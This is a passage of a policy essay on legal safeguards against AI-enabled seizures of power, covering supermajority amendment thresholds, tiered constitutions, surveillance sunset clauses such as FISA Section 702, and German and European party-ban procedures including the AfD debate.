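Robin Weisz, who sponsored North Dakota's measure to require 60 percent of the vote for constitutional amendments, made a more respectable case for that threshold. He complained that citizens were putting provisions in the constitution that belonged in statutes, and that lawmakers could not adjust them afterwards. He also thought outside money could sway a small state too easily. Outside money helped to defeat his measure. KFGO's *Voters reject higher bar to amend North Dakota’s constitution* (2026) reports that the Fairness Project, a progressive group based in Washington,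 spent more than $1.9 million against it, while a fund aligned with the governor spent over $1.5 million in favour.

The same 60 percent threshold would have had very different effects in the two Dakotas. Most recent amendments in North Dakota won more than 60 percent of the vote. In South Dakota, no ballot measure that passed in the previous five years had done so, according to *Did any SD ballot issue pass by 60% in past 5 years?* (DeCock, 2026).

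Voters sometimes approve higher thresholds. Between 2000 and 2024 they approved four of 11 measures on supermajority requirements, by Ballotpedia's count. Florida adopted its 60 percent rule in 2006 with 57.8 percent of the vote, less than the rule itself requires. Since then, 13 citizen-led amendments there have failed despite winning a majority, according to Democracy Docket's *Republicans are desperate to crack down on direct democracy*. One was an abortion-rights amendment that received 57 percent in 2024.

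Missouri's Amendment 6 matters most for AI safeguards. Lawmakers now need 80 percent of both chambers to propose changing or repealing a citizen initiative (Kohler, 2026, *Missouri Voters Just Made It Much Harder for Lawmakers*). The change must then go to another popular vote (Kellogg, 2026, *Missouri passes Amendment 6*). If the 80 percent is a share of all members, seven of the 34 senators can block a proposal. The protection covers citizen-initiated statutes as well as constitutional amendments. A Missouri statute limiting police drones would be entrenched from its first day if citizens passed it by initiative, but not if the legislature passed it.

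Citizens can still repeal such a law through another initiative, which needs only a simple majority. This lets them correct a mistake when a few senators refuse to, but a popular governor's supporters could use the same route.

The new clauses in Missouri and Montana also call the initiative a "fundamental right". Derek Clinger, a scholar of state constitutions, says in *To Protect Direct Democracy, Two States Are Mulling a New Approach* (Sabino, 2026) that courts will therefore apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding standard, to laws that obstruct the initiative.

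In 2026, voters refused to raise the threshold for themselves but agreed to raise it for politicians. The campaigns were mostly about abortion, health care and taxes, so the pattern might not hold for AI. Still, drafters have good reason to make a safeguard hard for the legislature to repeal while letting voters change it by a simple majority.

### What a state constitution can reach

A state amendment can bind the governor, the state and local police, and everyone who buys technology for them. It could bar the state from buying armed drones that a single person can launch, or require a court order before police use AI to track people through a city's cameras.

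There is precedent for a power grab at the state level. In January 1947 Herman Talmadge, whom Georgia's legislature had chosen as governor in a disputed succession, used state troopers to remove the sitting governor from his office. Talmadge gave up the office two months later, when the state's supreme court ruled against him. His troopers could have refused the order, which automated police probably could not do.

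The amendment could also cover the state's National Guard, but only while the governor commands it. A president can take command by calling the Guard into federal service. Minnesota's governor objected in the 1980s to sending his Guard to train in Central America, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990) that Congress could order the training without his consent. In June 2025, President Trump took control of about 4,000 members of California's Guard against the governor's wishes. That December, the Supreme Court refused for the time being to let him deploy the Guard in Illinois, but it relied on a federal statute, not Illinois law.

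No state can regulate federal forces or agencies. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over "the Constitution or Laws of any State", so moving a rule from a state statute into a state constitution gives it no extra protection against federal law. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that a state could not fine a postal driver for lacking a state driving licence. By the same reasoning, a state probably could not require the operator of a federal drone to get a state permit.

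A state can refuse to help the federal government, which may not order state officers to carry out a federal programme (*Printz v. United States*, 1997). A state constitutional amendment could therefore forbid state police to take part in a federal AI surveillance operation and restrict what they share from state cameras and driving records. This would deprive a president of local staff and some data, though both matter less as AI improves and federal agencies collect or buy more data themselves.

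Congress could also override, or preempt, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing many such laws. President Trump responded in December with an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds. An executive order can't cancel a state law without authority from Congress. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law that would preempt many state rules, as Bomboy reported, but no general preemption law appears to have passed since. In the December order, Trump instructed officials not to propose preempting lawful state rules on a state's own procurement and use of AI. That exception allows for the kind of amendment discussed here, although Congress would not have to keep it.

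### Prospects for three designs

A federal amendment limiting one person's command of automated force would offer the most protection but is the least likely to pass. Congress last proposed a successful amendment 55 years ago, which suggests that an amendment on any subject has about a 2 percent chance each year. An amendment on AI probably has less than a 2 percent chance over the next five years. Democrats won the Senate in November 2026 but are far from two thirds, and Republicans would see a limit introduced now as an attack on their president. Exempting him would help, as exempting Truman helped the Twenty-second Amendment. Drafters would also need a text that each party could imagine using against the other's president.

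A state amendment on the state's own use of AI could realistically pass within one or two elections, especially where citizens can propose it. Voters like privacy amendments, and a rule requiring two people to authorize armed drones is easy to explain. Police unions and suppliers would probably oppose it. Missouri is a good place to start because of Amendment 6, and Montana because its voters have already added protection for electronic data to their constitution. The drawback is that such an amendment controls only a small amount of force. It would protect most against a power grab by a governor, and much less against one by a president or the head of an AI company.

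Passing matching amendments in several states is slower but has good precedents, most of which Dinan describes. In 2005 the Supreme Court let a city take homes for economic development, and a dozen states then amended their constitutions to forbid this, several of them in 2006. Ten states amended theirs to protect abortion in the two and a half years after the court ended the federal right in 2022. Two thirds of the states have added rights for crime victims since 1982. If ten large states required the same two-person control in everything their police bought, suppliers might build it into their standard products, some of which would go to federal agencies, although a president could still order a version without it.

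Even if many states amend their own constitutions, a federal amendment may not follow. Half of the states have put equal rights for women and men into their own constitutions, yet the federal Equal Rights Amendment had only 35 ratifications, three too few, when its deadline passed in 1982.

The event most likely to improve the odds of a federal amendment is a failed power grab, or a serious misuse of automated force, that frightens both parties but leaves Congress working. A court ruling that Congress lacks the power to limit a president's command by statute could also help, much as the 1970 ruling on the voting age did. A preemption law without an exception for a state's own use of AI would greatly weaken both state designs. So would a Supreme Court decision allowing presidents to take over the Guard at will, since governors would then lose the largest force that a state amendment can regulate.

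## Keeping an entrenched rule adjustable: tiers, sunsets and reviews

If 38 US states ratified a limit on automated force, correcting a mistake in it would also take 38 states. Drafters can reduce this problem by heavily entrenching only part of a safeguard, or by setting dates on which lawmakers must review it.

### Different majorities for different articles

Tiered amendment requires different majorities or steps to change different parts of a constitution. Dixon and Landau (2018) make the fullest case for it in *Tiered Constitutional Design*. They argue that if every article is hard to amend, politicians who need a change put pressure on judges to reinterpret the text, or scrap the constitution. If every article is easy to amend, a temporary majority can use amendments to weaken democracy. Politicians also have less reason to negotiate a compromise that the next majority can undo, as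 an essay on the law blog Balkinization (2022) discusses. Dixon and Landau would make most of a constitution easy to change and a small core hard, rather than choose one medium level of difficulty for all of it.

*Justification by constitution and tiered constitutional design?* (2024) similarly argues for heavily entrenching a "democratic minimum core", about which citizens have less room for reasonable disagreement.

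South Africa's 1996 constitution sets out its amendment tiers in section 74. The National Assembly has 400 members, and each of the nine provinces has one vote on amendments in the second chamber.

| What the amendment changes | Votes in the National Assembly | Provinces that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| The founding values in section 1, or the rule protecting them | 300 (75%) | 6 |
| The Bill of Rights | 267 (two thirds) | 6 |
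| Anything else | 267 (two thirds) | 6, but only if it affects the provinces or their chamber |

The founding values include regular elections and the rule of law, and a lawyer can connect almost any serious change to the rule of law. In 2021 the government tried to amend the property article so that the state could take land without compensation. Some opponents argued that this affected the founding values and so needed 75 percent. The bill won only 204 votes, so it failed under either rule and no court had to decide which applied.

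Canada's Constitution Act of 1982 has five procedures and assigns subjects to them by name.

| Subject | Who must agree, besides the federal parliament |
|---|---|
| The monarchy, the composition of the Supreme Court, the amendment rules and a few others | All ten provinces |
| Anything that no other procedure covers | Seven provinces with half of the population |
| Matters that concern only some provinces | Those provinces |
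| Most rules on the federal government and parliament | Nobody |
| A province's own constitution | The province alone, without the federal parliament |

Even this list left room for dispute. In 2013 the Canadian government appointed Marc Nadon, a federal judge, to one of the three Supreme Court seats reserved for Quebec. When critics questioned whether he was eligible, the government added a clause to a budget bill declaring that he was. The Supreme Court held by six to one that "composition" includes the rules on who may sit, so changing them required the consent of all ten provinces. A month later it ruled that parliament also could not introduce advisory elections for senators on its own.

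Ecuador's constitution describes its tiers in broader language. For example, changes to the state's "fundamental structure" need a referendum. The Constitutional Court decides which procedure applies. In 2014 the court allowed the National Assembly to abolish the limit on presidential re-election by a two-thirds vote, without a referendum. The Assembly did so in 2015, by 100 votes to 8. Voters restored the limit in 2018.

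Who decides which tier a change belongs to can matter as much as the majority that tier requires. For an AI safeguard, a list of protected articles is easier to check than a phrase like "fundamental structure". The constitution should send doubtful cases to the harder procedure. Dixon and Landau accept that courts often enforce tiers imperfectly, and expect a tier to slow an antidemocratic change more often than to stop it.

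### When a surveillance power expires

The best-known sunset clauses are in US surveillance law. The Patriot Act of 2001 put expiry dates on 16 of its provisions, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The government used one of the other two, Section 215, to collect records of most Americans' phone calls in bulk. Section 215 lapsed for about two days in 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection when it restored the provision. It lapsed again in 2020, and Congress did not revive it.

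Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed intelligence agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone, email and cloud companies. A special court approved the programme each year but not the individual targets. The agencies also collected messages that Americans sent to those targets, and the FBI could search for these messages without a warrant.

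Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and set a new one at each renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes these renewals as the usual occasion for changing the law. The 2024 renewal banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, and required the FBI's deputy director to approve most searches for politicians and journalists. But the deadline also gave the agencies a chance to ask for more, and the renewal let them collect information about drug trafficking and widened the range of companies they could compel to help.

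Some of the limits that critics won had little effect. From 2018 to 2024 the FBI needed a warrant for a small class of searches in criminal investigations. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the FBI conducted dozens of these searches and never got a warrant. But the FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Jim Jordan, the House Judiciary chairman, voted against the 2024 renewal but later said its reforms had "made a huge difference", according to a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

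In April 2026 Congress extended Section 702 by ten days and then until June 12. CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) called such extensions "a regular ritual". On June 11 the House failed to pass another extension, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported, and Section 702 expired the next day for the first time. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reported that Democratic support had collapsed after President Trump chose a loyalist, Bill Pulte, to lead the national intelligence office temporarily.

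Renewal was routine for 18 years, until enough members distrusted the person who would hold the power. Refusing to renew was also much easier than repeal, which would have needed the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. This supports putting an expiry date on any power to use AI surveillance or automated force inside the country, as Britain does with its law on military discipline.

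The surveillance continued, however. The court had approved the programme for another year in March, and the law lets existing approvals run their full term, in this case until March 17, 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the government would then generally need a court order for each target. It also reports that two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. The Bush administration had similarly claimed authority from another source for its warrantless wiretaps. A sunset on automated force should therefore not allow a long transition, and should state that no other law supplies the expired power.

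By November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to put a renewal of Section 702 into the annual defense bill. Two leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to renew it before the new Congress met, while Senator Ron Wyden opposed doing so without major reforms.

### Why limits should not expire

When a rule has an expiry date, the people who want to keep it must find the votes to renew it. This burden falls on the defenders of a limit as much as on people who want to keep a power, so Jefferson's remedy of expiry dates suits safeguards badly. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 without a repeal vote because Congress had not renewed it.

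A single law can contain both a power and a limit. The repeal of June 2026 removed the entire title that included Section 702. Another section of that title had required a court order for surveillance targeting Americans abroad, which the attorney general could previously approve alone. Congress seems to have let this protection lapse along with the power.

Limits therefore need a review that leaves the rule in force if lawmakers do nothing. But a review can become routine more easily than a renewal, because nothing happens when lawmakers neglect it. Lawmakers can be careless even with renewals. In 2006 Congress extended for 25 years a rule that made states and counties with a history of racial discrimination get federal approval for changes to their voting laws. The Senate vote was 98 to 0. Congress kept a formula that identified those places using data from the 1960s and early 1970s. In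 2013 the Supreme Court struck it down as out of date, by five votes to four, and the approval rule has had almost no effect since.

Drafters can press lawmakers to review a limit on time by tying the deadline to a power the government wants. For example, if parliament misses a review, the rule could keep the limit in force and bar the police and army from deploying new automated systems until parliament votes. This could delay useful equipment when parliament is deadlocked, but it gives the government a reason to hold the review.

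### Reviews in the EU and in American states

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by risk, combines regular reviews with a fast way to change details. The 2024 text requires the European Commission to check every year whether the lists of high-risk and prohibited uses need changing. The Commission must also evaluate the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list, within areas the act names, if the use is at least as risky as those already listed. It can remove a use only if that use no longer poses a significant risk and the removal doesn't reduce overall protection. Loosening therefore takes a stronger justification than tightening, though not more votes. The Commission also updates the compute threshold for general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations counts as having "high-impact capabilities",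 which bring extra duties. Each of these changes takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where member governments sit, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

The largest changes to the EU AI Act so far came through ordinary legislation, before the act's first full evaluation. The Commission proposed them on November 19, 2025, and they took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Most duties for high-risk systems would have started six days later. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses, such as hiring and policing, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. It also prohibited two more practices. Raposo, who thinks the act overregulates, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU had only gained time.

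A review schedule doesn't stop a majority from changing an ordinary law between reviews. Postponing a limit's start date can have much the same effect as repealing the limit, so a safeguard against a power grab should apply from the day it passes.

Fourteen American states require a vote every 10 to 20 years on whether to call a convention to review the entire constitution. This resembles Jefferson's plan, except that the old constitution survives if voters say no, as they nearly always do. Michigan asks its voters every 16 years (Arney, 2026, *Constitutional convention fails, Money Out of Politics approved*), and they refused again in November 2026. No such vote has led to a convention since Rhode Island's in 1986. Oklahoma's constitution requires the question at least every 20 years, but the legislature last put it to voters in 1970.

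Voters who would correct one article may not want to reopen the others. A review of an AI safeguard should therefore offer them, or parliament, a specific correction. Oklahoma's record is also a reason not to let the legislature decide whether the review happens.

### A worked design

The following design, for a single-chamber parliament of 200 members, divides a safeguard into three tiers. All thresholds are shares of the full membership.

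| Part of the safeguard | Votes to loosen | Votes to tighten | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core principle: no single branch may turn automated force or mass surveillance against the population | 150 (three quarters) | 101 | None |
| Institutional duties, such as approval of each operation by parliament and the constitutional court | 134 (two thirds) | 101 | None |
| Technical definitions, in an ordinary law | 134 (two thirds) | 101 | Every three years |

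The voting rules belong in the top tier. Otherwise a government could change them first and then the provisions they protect, as Fidesz did with Hungary's four-fifths rule. The constitution must also authorize the higher majority needed to loosen a definition, because an ordinary law can't impose it on later parliaments. Before a bill takes effect, the constitutional court decides whether it loosens or tightens the definition, and treats a bill that does both as loosening.

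Parliament tightens the safeguard by passing an ordinary law that adds to the constitution's minimum. Reversing an addition takes 101 votes until parliament has confirmed it after the next election, and 134 votes after that. If the higher threshold applied immediately, a bare majority could bind every later parliament.

Suppose the definition covers targeting software built on models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Three years later, models trained with fewer calculations can do the same work, but software built on them falls outside the definition. An expert body recommends dropping the number, and parliament agrees by 108 votes to 92. If the number had been part of the core principle, and changing it had required a three-quarters majority, 51 of the 200 members could have blocked the change. Parliament should also be free to act before the three years are up. Until it does,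 the court can apply the core principle, which contains no number.

A definition that proves too broad is harder to correct. If it covered the robots that police use to defuse bombs, exempting them would take 134 votes. A group of 67 members could demand something in return for their votes, as the German Greens did over the debt brake. Defining systems by what they do to people, rather than by how developers build them, would make an overly broad definition less likely.

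Suppose that one party wins 120 seats, or 60 percent, and its leader wants sole command of the army's drones. He is 30 votes short of changing the core principle and 14 short of weakening the duties or narrowing a confirmed definition. His 120 votes would have been just enough under a three-fifths threshold, which Brazil uses for constitutional amendments. If he blocks the review, every limit stays in force and the army can't field new systems. If the limits had carried a sunset clause, he could have let them lapse, because the 80 opposition members could not have renewed them alone.

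He can still get around the design in two ways. If no election has passed since parliament dropped the number from the definition, his party can restore it with 101 votes, and software built on smaller models would again fall outside the definition. He can also leave the text alone and have his members approve each operation, as under the sample clause. Only the court could then stop him, so the rules protecting it also need at least the two-thirds threshold.

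He could also use the lower threshold for tightening. With 101 votes he could forbid regional police from using automated systems, call this a tightening, and leave the national army as the only force that has them. The court should therefore count a change as tightening only if it restrains the national government at least as much as everyone else.

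## Banning a party: the German procedure

Supermajorities and review dates restrain people who already hold power. Under Article 21 of the Basic Law, the Federal Constitutional Court can act earlier and ban a party that works to abolish democracy, ideally long before it wins a majority. The court has banned two parties, in 1952 and 1956.

### From application to dissolution

Only the federal government, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat can ask the Federal Constitutional Court to ban a nationwide party. A state government may apply to ban a party that operates only in that state. *Procedural Fairness in a Militant Democracy* explains that the drafters of the Basic Law left the decision to judges because they saw danger both in a democracy doing nothing against a totalitarian movement and in politicians turning the tools of militant democracy against democracy itself.

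The court first decides from the written submissions whether the application has enough prospect of success to justify a full case. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, any decision against the party then needs two thirds of the panel's members, or six of the eight judges. If the application succeeds, the court dissolves the party and forbids anyone to set up a substitute, and it may also confiscate the party's property. Until the court rules against the party, no authority may act against its existence, however hostile the party is to the constitution.

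### The bans of the 1950s

Former Nazis founded the Socialist Reich Party (SRP) in 1949, and it won 11 percent of the vote in Lower Saxony in May 1951. The federal government applied for a ban that November, and the court granted it eleven months later. The judges held that a party's real aims matter more than its stated ones. They inferred the SRP's aims from its leaders' Nazi careers, its top-down organization and its propaganda. They also defined the "free democratic basic order" that Article 21 protects, with a list that included human rights, independent courts and the right to form an opposition.

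The government applied to ban the Communist Party (KPD) in the same month, but that case took almost five years. The party's vote fell from 5.7 percent in 1949 to 2.2 percent in 1953. The court banned it anyway in August 1956, holding that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future.

The ban had harsh consequences for individuals. In the 1950s and 1960s, prosecutors investigated more than 100,000 people for communist activity, and courts convicted several thousand. In 1968 the authorities allowed communists to found a new party, the DKP.

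### The case that informants stopped

In 2001 all three possible applicants asked the court to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party founded in 1964. It then emerged that intelligence agencies had paid informants on the party's national and state boards, and that the applications quoted some of them. The judges could not be sure which statements reflected the party's own will. The NPD also argued that informants had revealed its legal strategy to the state.

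Four of the seven judges who heard the case wanted to continue and three wanted to stop. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Discontinuation of proceedings regarding the prohibition of the National Democratic Party* explains that rejecting the party's request to end the case would itself have been a decision against the party and so needed a two-thirds majority. The case therefore ended in March 2003 without a ruling on whether the NPD was unconstitutional.

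The Bundesrat applied again to ban the NPD in December 2013, this time alone. Theil (2017), in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*, notes that the Bundesrat first had to assure the court that no informants remained in the party's leadership. The interior ministers and other officials gave written assurances, which the court believed partly because a false one would have carried serious personal and political risks for whoever signed it. The agencies must now drop such informants by the time politicians announce that they intend to apply, and the applicant must show that its evidence doesn't come from informants. A breach normally ends the case, unless the danger from the party clearly outweighs it.

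### The test since 2017

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) sets out the current test, under which the protected order consists of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, including the state's monopoly on force. This is narrower than the list in Article 79(3), so a party may campaign for a constitutional monarchy or for abolishing the German states. It may also reject parliament in favour of referendums, but not in favour of a one-party state.

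The applicant must prove the party's intentions from its aims or its adherents' behaviour. Programmes, training material and leaders' speeches, including those in parliament, count as evidence. An ordinary member's political statement counts only if the party approved or tolerated it. The court will not hold a party responsible for an outsider's crime merely because the party helped create a hostile climate. It requires a firmer link, such as material help or the involvement of members.

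To be banned, a party must work systematically to put its unconstitutional opinions into practice, not just hold them, though it need not break the law or pose a concrete danger yet. There must also be "specific and weighty indications" that it could succeed, a condition the court calls potentiality. The judges look at membership, money, election results, allies, public offices and methods. Violence weighs heavily, and so does an "atmosphere of fear", even if the party creates it only in one region. By requiring potentiality, the court openly abandoned its 1956 position on the KPD.

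The NPD met every condition for a ban except the last. The judges found unanimously that it wanted an authoritarian state for ethnic Germans, which violated human dignity and democracy, and that it was actively working towards one. But it had fewer than 6,000 members and had won only 1.3 percent of the vote in the 2013 federal election. It had no seats in the Bundestag or any state parliament, and none of the parties that did would work with it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) mentions the tiny village of Jamel as a special case in the party's attempts to dominate territory. The court left intimidation by NPD supporters to the police and the criminal courts.

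If a party meets all the conditions, the court must ban it. The court rejected a separate test of whether a ban would be proportionate, so the political choice is left to the bodies that decide whether to apply for a ban.

### Withdrawing public money

In the 2017 case the court hinted that parliament could create a milder sanction, according to the research service of the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz (2024). Parliament amended Article 21 that July. The court can now exclude a party from state funding for six years, which also ends tax advantages for the party and its donors. The party must still be working to undermine or abolish the democratic order, but it need not be capable of succeeding.

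The government, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat applied for this sanction against the NPD in 2019. The party renamed itself Die Heimat ("The Homeland") in 2023 and did not attend the hearing. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024) reports that the judges ruled unanimously against the party in January 2024. They also held that the new sanction does not violate the eternity clause, because that clause protects equal opportunities only for parties that respect basic democratic principles.

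The ruling took little money from Die Heimat, which had already lost its claim to state funding after winning 0.1 percent in the 2021 federal election. It mattered more as a precedent, and the BBC's *German court ban on state funding for Heimat* (2024) reported that people saw it as a model for dealing with the AfD. Maurer and Spahr's *Die Anwendbarkeit von Art. 21 Abs. 3 GG auf große Parteien* examines whether the sanction can apply to large parties. The court's wording suggests that it can, because if the sanction doesn't depend on a party's chances of success, good chances shouldn't protect a party from it. Applicants can also request the sanction as a fallback in a ban case.

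### Too weak, then too popular

| Party and ruling | Earlier election result | Time from application to ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRP, 1952 | 11% (Lower Saxony, 1951) | 11 months | Banned |
| KPD, 1956 | 2.2% (federal, 1953) | 4 years 9 months | Banned |
| NPD, 2003 | 0.4% (federal, 2002) | About 2 years | Case halted |
| NPD, 2017 | 1.3% (federal, 2013) | About 3 years | No ban |
| Die Heimat, 2024 | 0.1% (federal, 2021) | About 4½ years | Lost state funding |

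The potentiality condition protects small parties that do little harm, and it would probably have saved the KPD from being banned. But it makes politicians wait until a party is dangerous, and by then a ban may exclude millions of voters and provoke the crisis it was meant to prevent. The case may also take years, during which the party can keep growing.

The law is less responsible for this than it first appears. A party's success need only be possible, so one with 8 percent of the vote and seats in several parliaments would probably meet the condition. Proving its aims is harder, because a party can become more radical as it grows. The AfD began in 2013 mainly as a party opposed to the euro, so an application to ban it then would have had little evidence to rely on. It won 12.6 percent of the vote in the 2017 federal election and 20.8 percent in 2025.

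### The AfD in December 2026

In May 2025 Germany's domestic intelligence agency classified the whole AfD as confirmed right-wing extremist. The party sued, and the agency stopped using the label while the case was pending. In February 2026 an administrative court in Cologne barred the agency from using it until the court ruled on the main case. State agencies have separately applied the label to several of the party's branches, including Saxony-Anhalt's in 2023. Such a label can supply evidence for a ban, but it doesn't bind the Constitutional Court.

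The AfD clearly meets the potentiality condition. It now governs Saxony-Anhalt, where Ulrich Siegmund has taken the oath as premier, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Newsblog zur Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026). The legal dispute is therefore about what the AfD wants and whether its most radical members represent the whole party.

Supporters of a ban think the evidence is sufficient. The civil-rights group GFF published a legal opinion on the question in June 2026. In August, at least 1,051 jurists called in an open letter for immediate proceedings, arguing that the AfD's policies violate human dignity and democracy, as ntv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reported.

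On 28 August, Boris Pistorius, the SPD defence minister, and Cem Özdemir, the Green premier of Baden-Württemberg, proposed narrower proceedings focused on the AfD's branches in Thuringia, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg, where the wing that defines Germans by ancestry is strong. They did not expect a ban on the whole party, according to ntv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026).

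Section 46 of the Constitutional Court Act, reproduced in Bundeswahlleiterin's *Bundesverfassungsgerichtsgesetz*, lets the court limit a ban to a legally or organizationally independent part of a party. The Bundestag's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2015), argued that proportionality even requires such a limit when only one branch meets the conditions for a ban. The 2017 ruling weakened that argument by rejecting a separate proportionality test, but left section 46 in place. A partial ban would spare moderate members in other branches, but it might achieve little if members of the banned branches moved to those. The court would then have to decide which of their new groups were illegal substitutes.

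Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, a running record of the debate, covers most of the political positions. Chancellor Friedrich Merz of the CDU said in August that he would not rule out a ban on the ethnic nationalist wing, but that the hurdles were very high. After the election in Saxony-Anhalt, Hendrik Wüst, the CDU premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, called for a working group of federal and state experts to examine every legal option, including ones short of a ban. Andreas Bovenschulte, the SPD mayor of Bremen, supported him. Boris Rhein, the CDU premier of Hesse, opposed the review, saying that parties must beat the AfD politically.

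Calls for action grew as the vote on Siegmund approached. Several SPD state interior ministers wanted an examination of ban proceedings, according to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026). Gaugele's *AfD-Regierungschef?* (2026) reports that the federal justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, also asked for a systematic examination. Yet the SPD, Greens and Left won only 269 of the Bundestag's 630 seats in 2025, so they can't pass an application there without CDU/CSU votes.

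In an online INSA poll of 1,000 adults on 28 and 29 May 2026, before the election in Saxony-Anhalt, 47 percent opposed a ban, 38 percent supported one and 15 percent were undecided.

### Would a ban help?

The best argument for a ban is that the Basic Law does not exempt popular parties. If the AfD wants to deny some citizens equal rights, those citizens have a claim to protection however many people vote for it. A ban would also take away the organization, money and offices that turn opinions into power. Waiting makes a ban harder to obtain, as events in Saxony-Anhalt may soon show. An AfD interior minister there would oversee the state's surveillance of his own party and might learn who the state's informants are. The applicant in a ban case would also need his ministry's assurance that no informants remained in the party's leadership, which he could refuse to give. The court might proceed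 without that assurance, but the AfD would have grounds to ask it to stop the case.

Opponents worry about how voters would react. The AfD received more than ten million votes in the 2025 federal election, and a ban would not change those voters' minds. Frauke Rostalski, a law professor and member of the German Ethics Council, argued in a September column that excluding the party instead of answering it could damage citizens' trust in the state. She added that the issues that draw voters to the AfD, such as migration and the economy, would remain. Markus Söder, leader of the CSU, warned that proceedings could make the party a martyr. Rhein pointed out that a case could take years and still fail. Losing on the merits would be worse than bringing no case, because the AfD could present the ruling as proof that it is democratic.

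Past bans are only weak evidence of how AfD voters would respond to one, because neither of the parties banned in the 1950s had anything like the AfD's support. Within 16 years of the SRP ban, the NPD had won 61 seats in seven state parliaments, so demand for a far-right party had survived or returned. But the NPD narrowly missed entering the Bundestag in 1969, and then won no seats at state or federal level for 35 years. Some AfD voters might give up on elections or turn to violence, while others might choose another party.

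Not seeking a ban on the AfD could also reduce trust, especially among people whose citizenship its radicals question. In November 2023 AfD politicians met right-wing extremists in Potsdam and discussed pressing Germans from immigrant families to leave the country. After Correctiv revealed the meeting, 3.6 million people joined protests.

A ban would also change who can amend the constitution. In 1952 the court cancelled the SRP's seats and reduced the size of the affected parliaments accordingly. If all 152 seats that the AfD won in 2025 disappeared too, a two-thirds majority in the Bundestag would fall from 420 votes to 319. The governing CDU/CSU and SPD, which won 328 seats, could then amend the Basic Law without opposition votes in the Bundestag, though they would still need the Bundesrat. New elections in constituencies that the AfD had won would alter these numbers, but even people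 who want the ban should be uneasy about giving a government that much power.

Wüst's review seems the best next step, provided it has a deadline. It would test the evidence before anyone risks a failed application, and it could support a request to withdraw funding if the case for a ban proved too weak.

### Bans and AI-enabled power grabs

The potentiality condition depends heavily on how many members, voters and allies a party has. The judges thought the NPD harmless partly because its fewer than 6,000 members could do little. With AI systems for propaganda, hacking or controlling armed drones, a party that small might be far more dangerous. The court could still take this into account, because its list of factors is open and includes a party's methods. But the applicant would need evidence of these capabilities, which the party would have strong reasons to hide.

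The procedure is much weaker against a party that already governs. If a chancellor planning a self-coup had a loyal majority in the Bundestag, only the Bundesrat could apply for a ban, and that would take 35 of its 69 votes. A state government that included the chancellor's party would probably abstain, which has the same effect as voting no. Even the fastest ban took 11 months, and officials and police then had to enforce it. Article 21 would not apply to the head of an AI company who tried to seize power without a party.

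## Party bans in other countries and action against people who are not parties

Germany's Constitutional Court last banned a party in 1956. Since then, courts in Turkey and Thailand have dissolved parties that came first in national elections. European judges accepted the Turkish ban, but human rights groups condemned the most recent Thai one.

### The European test

The Islamist party Refah won about 22 percent of the vote in Turkey's 1995 election, more than any other party, and led a coalition government for a year. In January 1998 Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved it for working against secularism. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld the ban in *Refah Partisi v. Turkey* (2003).

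Under that court's test, a party may campaign to change the law or the constitution, as long as its methods are legal and democratic and the change is compatible with basic democratic principles. A state may ban a party that fails this standard if the ban meets a "pressing social need" and is proportionate. The judges look for plausible evidence that the danger to democracy is sufficiently imminent. They also consider whether the party is responsible for its members' words and acts, and whether these together amount to a plan for an undemocratic society.

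Refah's programme did not mention sharia, so the court relied on speeches by the party's leaders, members of parliament and a mayor. Some speakers had called for religious law or for separate legal systems for different faiths, and a few had hinted at force. Refah replied that these were isolated remarks and that it had proposed no such law while in office. The court thought Refah could hardly have done so with a centre-right coalition partner. It also cited a January 1997 opinion poll that put Refah at 38 percent and forecast 67 percent about four years later, enough to govern alone. The court held that a state need not wait until a party has seized power and begun carrying out its plans.

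That rule is sensible, but a four-year forecast based on one poll is weak evidence for dissolving a country's largest party. Refah's leaders said the army and big business wanted to get rid of them, and the generals had pressured them out of government in 1997. The judges found too little evidence that this was the real motive for the dissolution.

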